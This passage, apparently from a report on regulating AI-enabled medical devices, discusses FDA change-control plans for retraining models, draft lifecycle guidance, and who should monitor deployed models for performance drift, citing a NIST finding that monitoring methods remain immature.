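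For example, a manufacturer of a retinal model might propose a plan to retrain the segmentation network for a second make of scanner. The plan could state how many labelled scans the manufacturer would collect, what error rate the retrained model must achieve on them, and how the manufacturer would check that accuracy on the old scanner had not fallen. The FDA would decide whether to accept the plan. A hospital that connected the old model to the new scanner would skip all of these steps.

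The FDA's broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life is less far along. MedTech Dive reports that the agency published a draft in January 2025 and that Michelle Tarver, the head of its device centre, said the centre planned to issue a final version. The FDA has put the final version on its B-list of planned guidance, which has lower priority than the A-list.

The FDA's work on input monitoring is at an even earlier stage. Its *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real World* requests public comment on how to manage falling performance, including how to detect changes in inputs and outputs. The agency states that the request doesn't express proposed or final regulatory expectations. RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* reports that the FDA asked partly because input data can change and static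 benchmarks fail to predict how a device will perform in daily use.

Respondents disagreed about who should do the monitoring. According to MedTech Dive, hospitals and medical groups told the FDA that manufacturers should do it, and that many hospitals lack the resources to evaluate or monitor AI tools. But the hospital is usually the first to know that it has bought a new scanner or changed a protocol, and it holds the confirmed diagnoses needed to measure accuracy. A manufacturer can monitor its model properly only if the hospital shares that information.

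Neither side has an established method to follow. After three workshops and a literature review, the US standards agency NIST (2026) reported in March that best practices, validated methods and even common terminology for monitoring deployed AI were still nascent.
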